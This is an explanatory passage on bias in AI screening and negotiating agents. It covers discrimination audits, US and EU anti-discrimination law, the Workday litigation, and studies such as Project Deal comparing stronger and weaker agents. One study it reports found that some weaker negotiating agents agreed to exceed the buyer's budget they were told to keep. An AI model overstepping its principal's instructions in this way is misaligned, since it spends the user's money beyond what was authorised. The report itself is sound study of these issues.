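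The explanation is too little exploration, which Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had already proposed for people in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. If a Tufa doctor succeeds, the safest next choice is another Tufa doctor. When each hire has a 90 percent chance of success, somebody who gives all ten jobs in one class to the same group has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of never seeing a failure, and then has no reason to try anyone else. If an Aima doctor happens to fail early, the Aima may never get another chance to show that they can do the job.

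This doesn't lower the model's success rate, because every choice is equally likely to succeed, so models that are better at maximising successes won't correct the pattern by themselves. When Wu and colleagues made the groups differ, with success rates from 75 to 90 percent depending on the job, two models identified the best group for a class of job only 26.3 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. Doubling the number of vacancies to 80 didn't help. But the task was hard. Even someone who divided the 80 vacancies evenly, and so saw five results for each group in each class, would pick the right group only about 39 percent of the time.

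Telling the models to be fair or raising the randomness of their output had limited effects. Adding diversity to the stated objective worked best and brought most models below the score for random assignment. But if groups really differ in their success rates, this objective can reduce the number of successful hires.

Real applications contain more than a group label, which weakens the effect. In a version of the game about settling refugees, giving the models each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while giving them hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Many screening agents also judge each application in a fresh session and get no data on who succeeded, so the experiment is most relevant to agents that keep notes on past hires, suppliers or contractors. To check such an agent, an assessor can erase its memory and rerun recent cases. If a gap between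 groups disappears, the agent probably learned it while in use.

Unequal outcomes also depend on the kind of feedback a job provides. Onuchic describes a model in which an employer chooses between two workers and thinks one is very slightly more likely to be good. In a job where the employer learns mainly from successes, such as research, each month without a discovery lowers the employer's opinion of the favoured worker, and the other soon gets a turn. In a job where the employer learns mainly from failures, such as guarding a building, the employer's opinion of the favoured worker rises with each quiet night. The other worker gets a chance only if the favoured one fails, so a tiny initial difference can decide both careers. Payroll is closer to guarding a building, since people notice the clerk mainly when their pay is wrong.

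### When nobody knows the applicants' groups

Comparing real outcomes across groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and employers often don't know. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60 percent of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues tested a group's outcomes for a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported belonging to that group, so they could test outcomes for Black applicants in fewer than half of the 1,746 positions.

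They expect their totals to be too low, because they missed affected applicants and whole positions. The number of people affected is probably too low, but the share of positions with a problem could be higher or lower than 10.62 percent, since the positions they couldn't test may differ from the others. People who decline to state their race may also differ from people who answer. An employer can partly check this, because it knows the decision for every applicant. If the agent advances 27 percent of those who answered and 18 percent of those who didn't, the people who answered don't represent the rest well.

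The alternative is imputation, which means guessing each person's group from other information, such as a surname and a neighbourhood. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. Take equal numbers of white and Black applicants, with true selection rates of 30 and 22.5 percent, and a method that is right 80 percent of the time for both. The measured rates are

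labelled white: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 22.5 = 28.5 percent

labelled Black: 0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 24 percent

The true ratio is 0.75, but the measured ratio is 0.84, so the gap no longer triggers the four-fifths rule. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled white who are white, and b the share of people labelled Black who are Black. Here the measured gap is 7.5 × 0.6, or 4.5 points. If the employer knows a and b from a sample of people who stated their race, it can divide by 0.6 to recover the true gap. The correction also makes the margin of error at least 1.67 times as large.

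This formula works only if mislabelled people are as likely to advance as the rest of their group. That is often untrue when race is inferred from surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black, poorer neighbourhoods and advance 15 percent of the time, while the other half live elsewhere and advance 30 percent of the time, like white applicants. The true rate for Black applicants is 22.5 percent, which is 0.75 of the white rate. But if the method recognises only those in the mostly Black neighbourhoods and labels everyone else white, the measured rates are 15 and 30 percent, and the ratio is 0.5. Dividing by a + b − 1 would then exaggerate the gap further. The sample of people who stated their race should therefore be large enough to compare selection rates between those the method labels correctly and those it mislabels.

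## Applying the legal tests

Matched-pair audits and logs of real decisions support different legal claims. In the audit, the payroll agent advanced only one person in 60 of 1,000 pairs, and in 40 of those it advanced the man. Under US law, this is evidence of disparate treatment, treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. In the log, the agent advanced 30 percent of men and 22.5 percent of women. That could support a claim of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice leaves one group worse off without sufficient justification.

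The main federal statute on hiring discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all of them, and rejected applicants can also sue.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its rules on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, explains the reasoning in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion changes which cases federal agencies will pursue, but it doesn't amend the statute or bind the courts.

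### When a name changes the decision

Title VII forbids an employer to reject an applicant "because of" race or sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An assessor can run this test on an agent, whereas a court has to imagine the result for a human recruiter.

An accurate generalisation about a group is not a defence to a discrimination claim. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court found discrimination because the statute protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man. Using an agent that marks women down because of a real difference between the sexes therefore creates a legal problem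 even if the agent's predictions are good. Errors against women and errors against men also don't cancel out, so if an agent rejects six women and six men because of their names, all twelve have a complaint.

Intent is harder to establish, because a language model doesn't have motives the way a manager does. If the employer tells the agent to consider sex, intent is easy to show. If the agent infers sex from a first name without being asked, a court has to decide whether the employer intended the difference. The employer's position is weaker if it keeps using the agent after seeing an audit that shows the difference, but plaintiffs still can't count on establishing intent. In Mobley v. Workday, the leading case on hiring software, the judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in 2024 and let the disparate impact claims continue.

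Randomness also makes it hard for an individual applicant to prove that discrimination caused her rejection. Suppose an agent rejects a woman's application in 54 percent of repeated runs, but rejects the same application under a man's name in 46 percent. Her name clearly lowered her chances. But it accounts for only 8 of every 54 rejections, or about 15 percent, so she probably can't show that her own rejection was one of them. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes her case easier, because she can establish a violation by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have rejected her anyway, she can't get damages, but a court can still order the employer to stop discriminating.

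An agent that chooses its own steps can also treat people differently before it decides. If it searches for discrepancies only in women's work histories, and rejects a woman for one it wouldn't have looked for in a man's, her sex caused the rejection. A woman's claim is weaker if the extra check didn't change the decision, because she has to show some harm. Morla and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups in how often models asked for more information, but they point out that New York City's required bias audits don't examine such requests.

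### How disparate impact became law

In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII addresses the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. The Court therefore ruled against the company, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

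The court narrowed this rule in Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), a case about salmon canneries in Alaska. Most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the better-paid staff were white. The court held that this imbalance wasn't enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also required them to prove that the practice had no business justification. Congress reversed the second holding in the 1991 Act but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

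A disparate impact case now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

### Which practice caused the gap

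With an agent, it isn't obvious what counts as a particular practice. It could be the whole agent, its skills classifier, or its tendency to send fewer applicants from one group to the classifier. Under Title VII, if a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the process as one practice. An agent that stores only its final decisions fits this description well. If the agent keeps complete records, its steps can probably be separated, so a plaintiff may have to trace the gap in outcomes to one of them. Good records therefore give an employer a better defence at this stage, although the plaintiff's lawyers can also demand to see them.

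Tracing matters even if the final selection rates are equal. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency used a written exam that Black candidates failed disproportionately, then promoted enough of those who passed to give Black candidates a higher overall promotion rate. The Supreme Court held that the agency could not defend the exam by pointing to the final figures. By the same logic, an employer can't defend a biased classifier by showing that the agent's later steps make up for it.

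The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to apply the causation requirement strictly from the start, so that a plaintiff who can't yet identify a practice and offer plausible facts about its effects loses before trial. This would be a serious obstacle in cases about agents. A rejected applicant has only a rejection email, can't see the logs, and usually can't run matched applications through a private system. An employer that commissions an audit may be the only party that knows which step caused the gap in outcomes.

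### The four-fifths rule on one set of results

How large a disparity must be to count as evidence of adverse impact is partly a matter of convention. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

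One set of AgentFairBench results shows why those exceptions matter. Anthropic's Sonnet model judged 24 profiles directly, twice with each kind of name. It advanced the profiles in 24 of 48 calls when they had white men's names and in 31 of 48 when they had Black women's names, the highest rate of any group.

selection-rate ratio = (24 ÷ 48) ÷ (31 ÷ 48) = 0.500 ÷ 0.646 = 0.774

This is the only ratio below 0.80 in the 34 main sets of results. But one more favourable decision for a white man's name would have raised it to 0.806. If the calls were independent and the two groups had the same true rate, a ratio at least this far from 1 would be common, and the ratio would fall below 0.80 about one time in five.

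A simple two-sample test divides the difference between the rates by the amount of variation to expect from chance. The overall rate is 55 of 96, or 0.573, so

z = (0.646 − 0.500) ÷ √[0.573 × 0.427 × (1/48 + 1/48)] = 1.44

Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15 percent of the time. Courts usually look for a z of about 2 or more, so on this test the result isn't significant.

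However, the test assumes 96 unrelated applicants, and there were only 24 profiles. The same profiles appear under both kinds of name, so differences in their quality cancel out, but the test counts those differences as noise. This probably makes the gap look less certain than it is. On the other hand, two model calls on the same profile aren't independent, and comparing the highest and lowest of six groups makes gaps look larger. The value of 1.44 is therefore only a rough guide.

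The randomization test on the model's scores avoids the first problem, and it gave a corrected p-value of 0.003 for these results. It detected a difference that a test on the yes-or-no decisions alone could not, because a score out of 100 contains more information.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio of 0.774 | Investigating this model and prompt further | Whether chance explains the gap, and how real applicants would fare |
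| Two-sample z of 1.44 | Treating the decision counts alone as weak evidence | Whether the true rates are equal |
| Adjusted p of 0.003 for scores | Concluding that names affected the scores on these profiles | Which group differs from the rest, and how many decisions would change |

Showing disparate impact in the legal sense requires the outcomes of real applicants for a real job. None of these results shows it, because Morla and colleagues chose their profiles by hand. Since the profiles are identical except for the name, a real difference between the groups would be disparate treatment. The legal test is the same even though white men had the lower rate. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court held that majority-group plaintiffs face no extra burden in disparate treatment cases, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same is true of disparate impact.

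For real applicants, the ratio and the significance test should be read together. With 200 men and 200 women, the payroll agent's rates of 30 and 22.5 percent give a ratio of 0.75 and a z of only 1.70. With 400 of each, the ratio is the same but z is 2.41, and an employer would have difficulty attributing the gap to chance. If an agent advanced 30 percent of 10,000 men and 27 percent of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.90 would pass easily, though chance would almost never produce such a gap. An employer that checked only the ratio would overlook that 300 fewer women than men advanced.

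### What counts as business necessity

Once a plaintiff has shown a disparity, the employer has to justify the practice. The Uniform Guidelines call for a validation study showing that the agent's scores predict later job performance, that the agent tests a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait needed for the job. For payroll clerks, a realistic exercise in correcting wage records would be a reasonable start.

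Agents are harder to validate than exams because they may not give everyone the same test. If an agent checks one applicant's certificate and asks another for a work sample, a single measure of accuracy combines the results of two different procedures. Employers should validate the entire agent on applicants like their own, and repeat the validation if the vendor replaces the model. A vendor's study at another company can help if the jobs and applicants are similar. Under the guidelines, the vendor's reputation or sales literature is not a substitute for evidence.

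The Office of Legal Counsel objects that all this goes far beyond the statute. It counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each kind of study, and argues that few employers can understand them. In its view, a practice need only be a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. It presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job related, and would hold employers liable only for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job.

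On this reading, most screening agents would pass, but some might not, because an employer that can't explain what an agent responds to will struggle to explain how it helps. If tests showed that the payroll agent marked people down for playing a particular sport, the employer could justify screening applicants by saying it uses AI to find good clerks, but that wouldn't justify the deduction.

### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

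In older cases, a plaintiff who proposed a different exam had to argue about how it would have worked. With an agent, the employer or the plaintiff can rerun saved applications using another model, cutoff or set of tools and see who would have advanced, which makes alternatives much easier to find.

Proving that an alternative is equally effective is still difficult. Suppose the payroll agent advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, and 84 of these 105 turn out to be good clerks. A version that ignores employment gaps and relies more on a work sample advances 55 men and 50 women, and 83 of them turn out to be good. The selection-rate ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.91, with one fewer good clerk. With so few people, nobody can tell whether the second version is worse at picking good clerks.

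That uncertainty matters because the sides disagree about which party it should count against. The Office of Legal Counsel would let the employer keep its practice whenever the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable. Under a less strict reading, a court would weigh the evidence and could find the two versions equally good.

The employer must also have refused the alternative. An employer that uses a vendor's agent may be unable to retrain the model, but it can often turn off a tool, change a cutoff or buy a different product. If the vendor offers a version with a smaller gap and similar accuracy and the employer declines it without a reason, a plaintiff has good evidence of refusal.

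Some ways of reducing a gap are unlawful. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't lower the cutoff for women, even if the scores understate their ability.

Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) adds another limit. New Haven held a promotion exam for firefighters, then discarded the results because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate impact case. But the Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. This suggests that choosing between versions of an agent before using it is much safer than discarding its decisions afterwards. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter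 and treats even a race-neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The safest change for an employer is one that also makes the agent better at identifying good clerks, such as replacing an unreliable classifier.

### The June opinion and the case against it

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument starts from Ricci. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If each disparity can lead to a lawsuit, employers will be tempted to choose people by race to avoid disparities, and the Constitution forbids the government to push them into doing so. To avoid that conflict, the office reads Title VII as using disparities only to detect practices likely to conceal intentional discrimination.

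The office wants liability in employment discrimination cases only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. This approach has some support from the Supreme Court. In Inclusive Communities (2015), the court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based only on statistics would raise serious constitutional questions. In Louisiana v. Callais (2026), it read part of the Voting Rights Act as limiting liability in the way the office wants.

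The opinion is harder to reconcile with the statute's words. Congress required employers to prove "business necessity", and a practice can be convenient or helpful without being necessary in any ordinary sense. The office cites cases in which courts read "necessary" loosely, but "business necessity" comes from Griggs, where the company had a business reason. It thought the diploma and test requirements would generally improve its workforce, and it lost because it had not shown that they measured ability to do the job.

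The opinion's treatment of alternatives is a more serious problem. Its summary of the law correctly states that the plaintiff has to propose an alternative only after the employer has proved business necessity. But the opinion later treats evidence of an alternative as essential to any liability. Title VII joins the two routes to liability with "or", so a plaintiff can win without proposing an alternative if the employer fails to justify its practice.

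Griggs is also hard to fit into a theory about hidden intent, because Duke Power lost despite a finding that it hadn't intended to discriminate. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair account of the history, but the court gave a different reason for its decision.

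The opinion is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what the current Supreme Court might decide than as an account of the statute as it stands. Ricci left the constitutional question open, and Callais was about voting. Until the Supreme Court rules on employment, a trial judge can apply Griggs and the 1991 Act as before. Employers that drop disparate impact testing because of the opinion are taking a risk, especially since a later administration could withdraw it.

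### What federal agencies have changed

The Justice Department presented the opinion as a step in carrying out Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate impact liability. Its effects on the rules have been piecemeal. On 6 July, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Later that month, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports that employers, unions and others give the government with figures on the people they employ or represent. The agency approved that proposal by a 2–1 vote, but it must consider public comments and issue a final rule before the reports can end, as the law firm Seyfarth explains.

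The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) dates this change to 31 July and predicts that it will have limited effect on private employers. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the proposal does not itself repeal them.

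In late October, the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. Under that guidance, an agent that rejected everyone with a criminal record was an obvious risk. Title VII still applies, and the agency's announcement doesn't require employers to drop lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance.

If the Uniform Guidelines are withdrawn, the four-fifths rule will lose its official status in federal hiring. The selection-rate ratio will remain a useful summary of a gap, and courts can still use significance tests. Liability has always come from Title VII, not the guidelines. An employer should still keep the records needed to compare selection rates, because a private plaintiff may ask for them years later.

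### When a vendor supplies the agent

An employer that buys an agent remains responsible for whom it hires. Whether the vendor is also liable depends largely on Mobley v. Workday. Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

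Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. But Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf. In July 2024, the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their traditional role to Workday. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria mechanically.

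That reasoning would apply even more readily to a language-model agent that decides what to check and whom to reject. A company that sells a tool for sorting applicants by criteria the recruiter enters has a better defence. The developer of the underlying model is further removed from the hiring decision, since it may not know anyone is using the model for hiring. A vendor that tunes the model to screen applicants and runs it for employers is much more like Workday.

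In May 2025, the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. The common question is whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on them. This matters for vendors because a plaintiff who sues a vendor can combine cases from many employers, when a single employer may have too few to show a pattern. Pooling different jobs still carries its usual danger.

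The age claim is also outside the June opinion, in which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly does not address disparate impact claims about age. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), but employers can defend themselves by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that this part of the age discrimination law protects employees but not outside applicants. Those decisions don't bind the California court, but they would come up in an appeal.

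In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to subject the California company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

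These rulings allow the claims to proceed but don't establish that Workday's software discriminates. To prove that, the plaintiffs need evidence about the software's recommendations. To prepare for similar disputes, an employer should have a vendor contract that gives it access to logs, the right to audit, and notice of model changes. A vendor's promise to cover legal costs may help the employer financially, but it doesn't remove the employer's liability to applicants.

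### State law

The June opinion interprets only Title VII, so state discrimination laws still apply. One of the most direct is Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, which bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if doing so has the effect of discriminating against people because of a protected attribute. The law also forbids using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected attributes and requires employers to tell people that they use AI for these decisions. A finding about real outcomes is therefore directly relevant in Illinois, whatever the employer intended.

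Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2026, before the act's main duties took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189. A compliance plan written for the 2024 act may therefore follow rules that never applied.

California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, and they make whether an employer tested for bias relevant to a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, though finding a gap and not acting on it could hurt them.

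New York City requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 can therefore meet the audit requirement while giving applicants useful evidence for a lawsuit under another law.

The constitutional argument in the June opinion could eventually threaten state laws too. If the Constitution bars the federal government from pressuring employers to make decisions based on race, it also bars the states from doing so.

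### Lending

Lenders are subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B. As Morla and colleagues note, these cover every aspect of a credit transaction. An agent that approves men and women equally often but offers women higher interest rates would violate them, and a test of approvals alone would not detect the violation.

Regulation B has traditionally recognised an effects test similar to disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed removing the test, so lenders should check the current text before relying on older compliance guides. The change would not affect the ban on disparate treatment. For mortgages, the Supreme Court's Inclusive Communities decision supports disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and an agency can't overturn that decision by changing Regulation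 B.

A lender must also give rejected applicants the specific main reasons on request, if it hasn't already done so. A language-model agent's written explanation may not meet this duty. For example, if an agent attributes a rejection to income but approves the same application under a different name, the lender has both treated the applicant unequally and given a false reason.

### How European law differs

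The EU equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it objectively by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. This test is much stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, which requires only that the practice be helpful. An employer that could reach its aim with a less harmful version of the agent will struggle to show that the current one is necessary.

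EU law also gives applicants more help when they can't see how a decision was made. Once someone establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that none occurred. In Danfoss (1989), a Danish employer used a pay system that employees couldn't understand, and women there earned less on average than men. The EU's Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system wasn't discriminatory. In Meister (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court could take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. An employer that can't explain its agent's decisions is therefore in a weaker position under EU law than under the June opinion, which leaves the plaintiff to identify the cause.

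The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Systems that screen job applicants, assess individuals' creditworthiness or triage emergency patients are classified as high-risk. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For a preference-trained agent, the duty to examine data would presumably cover the raters' comparisons. An employer that screens applicants with such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

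These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has reportedly delayed them until December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the law on indirect discrimination, so a European applicant can already use that law to challenge an AI agent's decisions. The act also avoids part of the dispute in Mobley, because it gives the vendor its own obligations whether or not the vendor acts as the employer's agent.

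## Comparing how well agents serve different users

Discrimination law mainly protects the people an agent judges, but agents can also work better for some of their own users than for others. Suppose two new payroll clerks each have an agent negotiate their starting salary. One pays for a leading model and gets £31,000, while the other uses a free model and gets £30,000. The second clerk will earn £1,000 a year less for the same work, even though nobody considered race or sex.

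A gap can also arise when everyone uses the same agent, for example if it follows requests in standard English more reliably than requests in a dialect.

### How to measure the gap

Comparing paying subscribers with users of a free model won't isolate the effect of the agent, because subscribers probably have more money and more practice at giving instructions. The assessor should assign the agents at random or, better still, give each person both agents in separate runs with the same goods and instructions, so that differences between people cancel out.

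The assessor should count deals closed as well as compare prices, because an agent that walks away from every difficult negotiation can have excellent average prices and still leave its user with an unsold car. For errands, the assessor should measure the share of tasks the agent completes. User satisfaction needs a separate survey, since people may not notice a poor result, and users should answer it before they learn which agent they had.

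An assessor can give the same tasks to real users who speak different dialects. Because people can't be randomly assigned a dialect, the results will reflect everything that differs between the groups, including their experience with such software. The assessor can instead rewrite one set of requests in several dialects, which isolates the effect of the wording but may produce text that nobody would write.

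### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and what style they wanted their agent to use. Their answers shaped the agents' instructions. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

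Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until after a survey.

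| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, and having Haiku as an agent instead of Opus cost a buyer or seller about an eighth of that. In one case, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

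Comparing averages without matching the goods would have exaggerated the effect. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimate for the same item.

The price figures describe an advantage over other people in the market. If the buyer and the seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the effects on price nearly cancel, leaving it only 23 cents higher. The count of deals may also overstate the benefit of a better agent, because an item that one agent buys is no longer available to the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that giving everyone Opus would get each person two more deals.

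### What the users noticed

The survey found little sign that people with Haiku felt worse served. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages are weak evidence that people thought every deal was fair, because ratings of deals as unfair to opposite sides could cancel out.

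The rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This split is compatible with no preference, but also with a strong one. If 70 percent of people preferred their Opus results, a comparison of 28 people would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The data support Anthropic's report that many people ranked the weaker agent's results higher, but they can't establish that users don't notice the difference.

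The participants saw what their agents had done in all four markets before they ranked them. Real customers would see only one set of results, so they would find it even harder to notice.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who were trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle. The only real market used Opus throughout, so nobody lost money by being represented by Haiku. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the more powerful one gets better deals. Random assignment and the published regression results make the price gap credible for this market, but the gap could be much larger or smaller among strangers, or between a customer and a company.

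### Other negotiation experiments

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation, found a smaller disadvantage for buyers and a larger one for some sellers. Models bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The comparison used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models were paired. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained for the seller, buyers with one of three weaker models paid 1.1 to 2.1 percent more than buyers who also had DeepSeek-R1. When a weaker model bargained for the seller, the seller received 6.9 to 14.1 percent less.

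Homes dominate those percentages, because the average payment was about $1.4 million. Average discounts, which count every product equally, give a different result. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers got 6.11 percent off the retail price, while buyers with GPT-3.5 got 2.99 percent off and so paid about 3.3 percent more. The sellers' figures measure revenue, so they understate the loss of profit. If a product costs the seller $70 and normally sells for $94, a 14 percent price cut removes more than half of the profit.

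Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, agreed to exceed the buyer's budget in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Agents went over budget more often when budgets were low, so the buyers who could least afford to overspend faced a higher risk of it.

Zhu and colleagues also report that agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. They suggest that an agent stops pushing for a lower price once the price is within budget. That probably explains part of the gap, but part of it follows from the budgets themselves. If the budget is 10 percent below the retail price, any deal within budget has a discount of at least 10 percent.

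Newer experiments support the idea that the choice of agent matters, though none repeats Project Deal with real people and goods. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), flagship models achieved 98.9 percent of the greatest possible joint gain, mid-tier models 96.4 percent and basic models 91.0 percent. These figures measure how much the two sides gained together, which is a different advantage from getting a better price.

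But a model's size or general ability does not reliably predict how well it bargains. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the very small GPT-4.1-nano frequently captured the entire surplus when selling a house, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from a strong position. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every shopping agent tended to accept the first proposal it received, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. A user who pays for a strong model could still overpay if the most expensive seller replies first.

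How well an agent serves a user may also depend on the user's instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write their own instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, and depended on who had written the instructions. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), they call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest that it is a new source of inequality.

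Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, and notes the tension between the two results. One possible explanation is that Claude interviewed people about their goals in Project Deal, which may have helped those who would have written poor instructions themselves. An assessor could test this by interviewing half the users and asking the rest to write their own prompts.

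### Users who write in different dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked real users to complete online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks for white Americans who spoke standard American English, and in 39.4 percent for Black Americans who spoke African American Language. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks.

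Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Language. Younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5 and 46.2 percent, with no significant differences between countries.

The groups differed in race as well as dialect, so wording alone may not explain the gap. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0 percent of tasks for speakers of African American Language and 25.2 percent for the other group. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with human users and attributed 62.2 percent of the failures to the user, who might, for instance, have carried out only part of the task. Such failures still matter to a shop, because an agent that confirmed each request before acting might prevent them.

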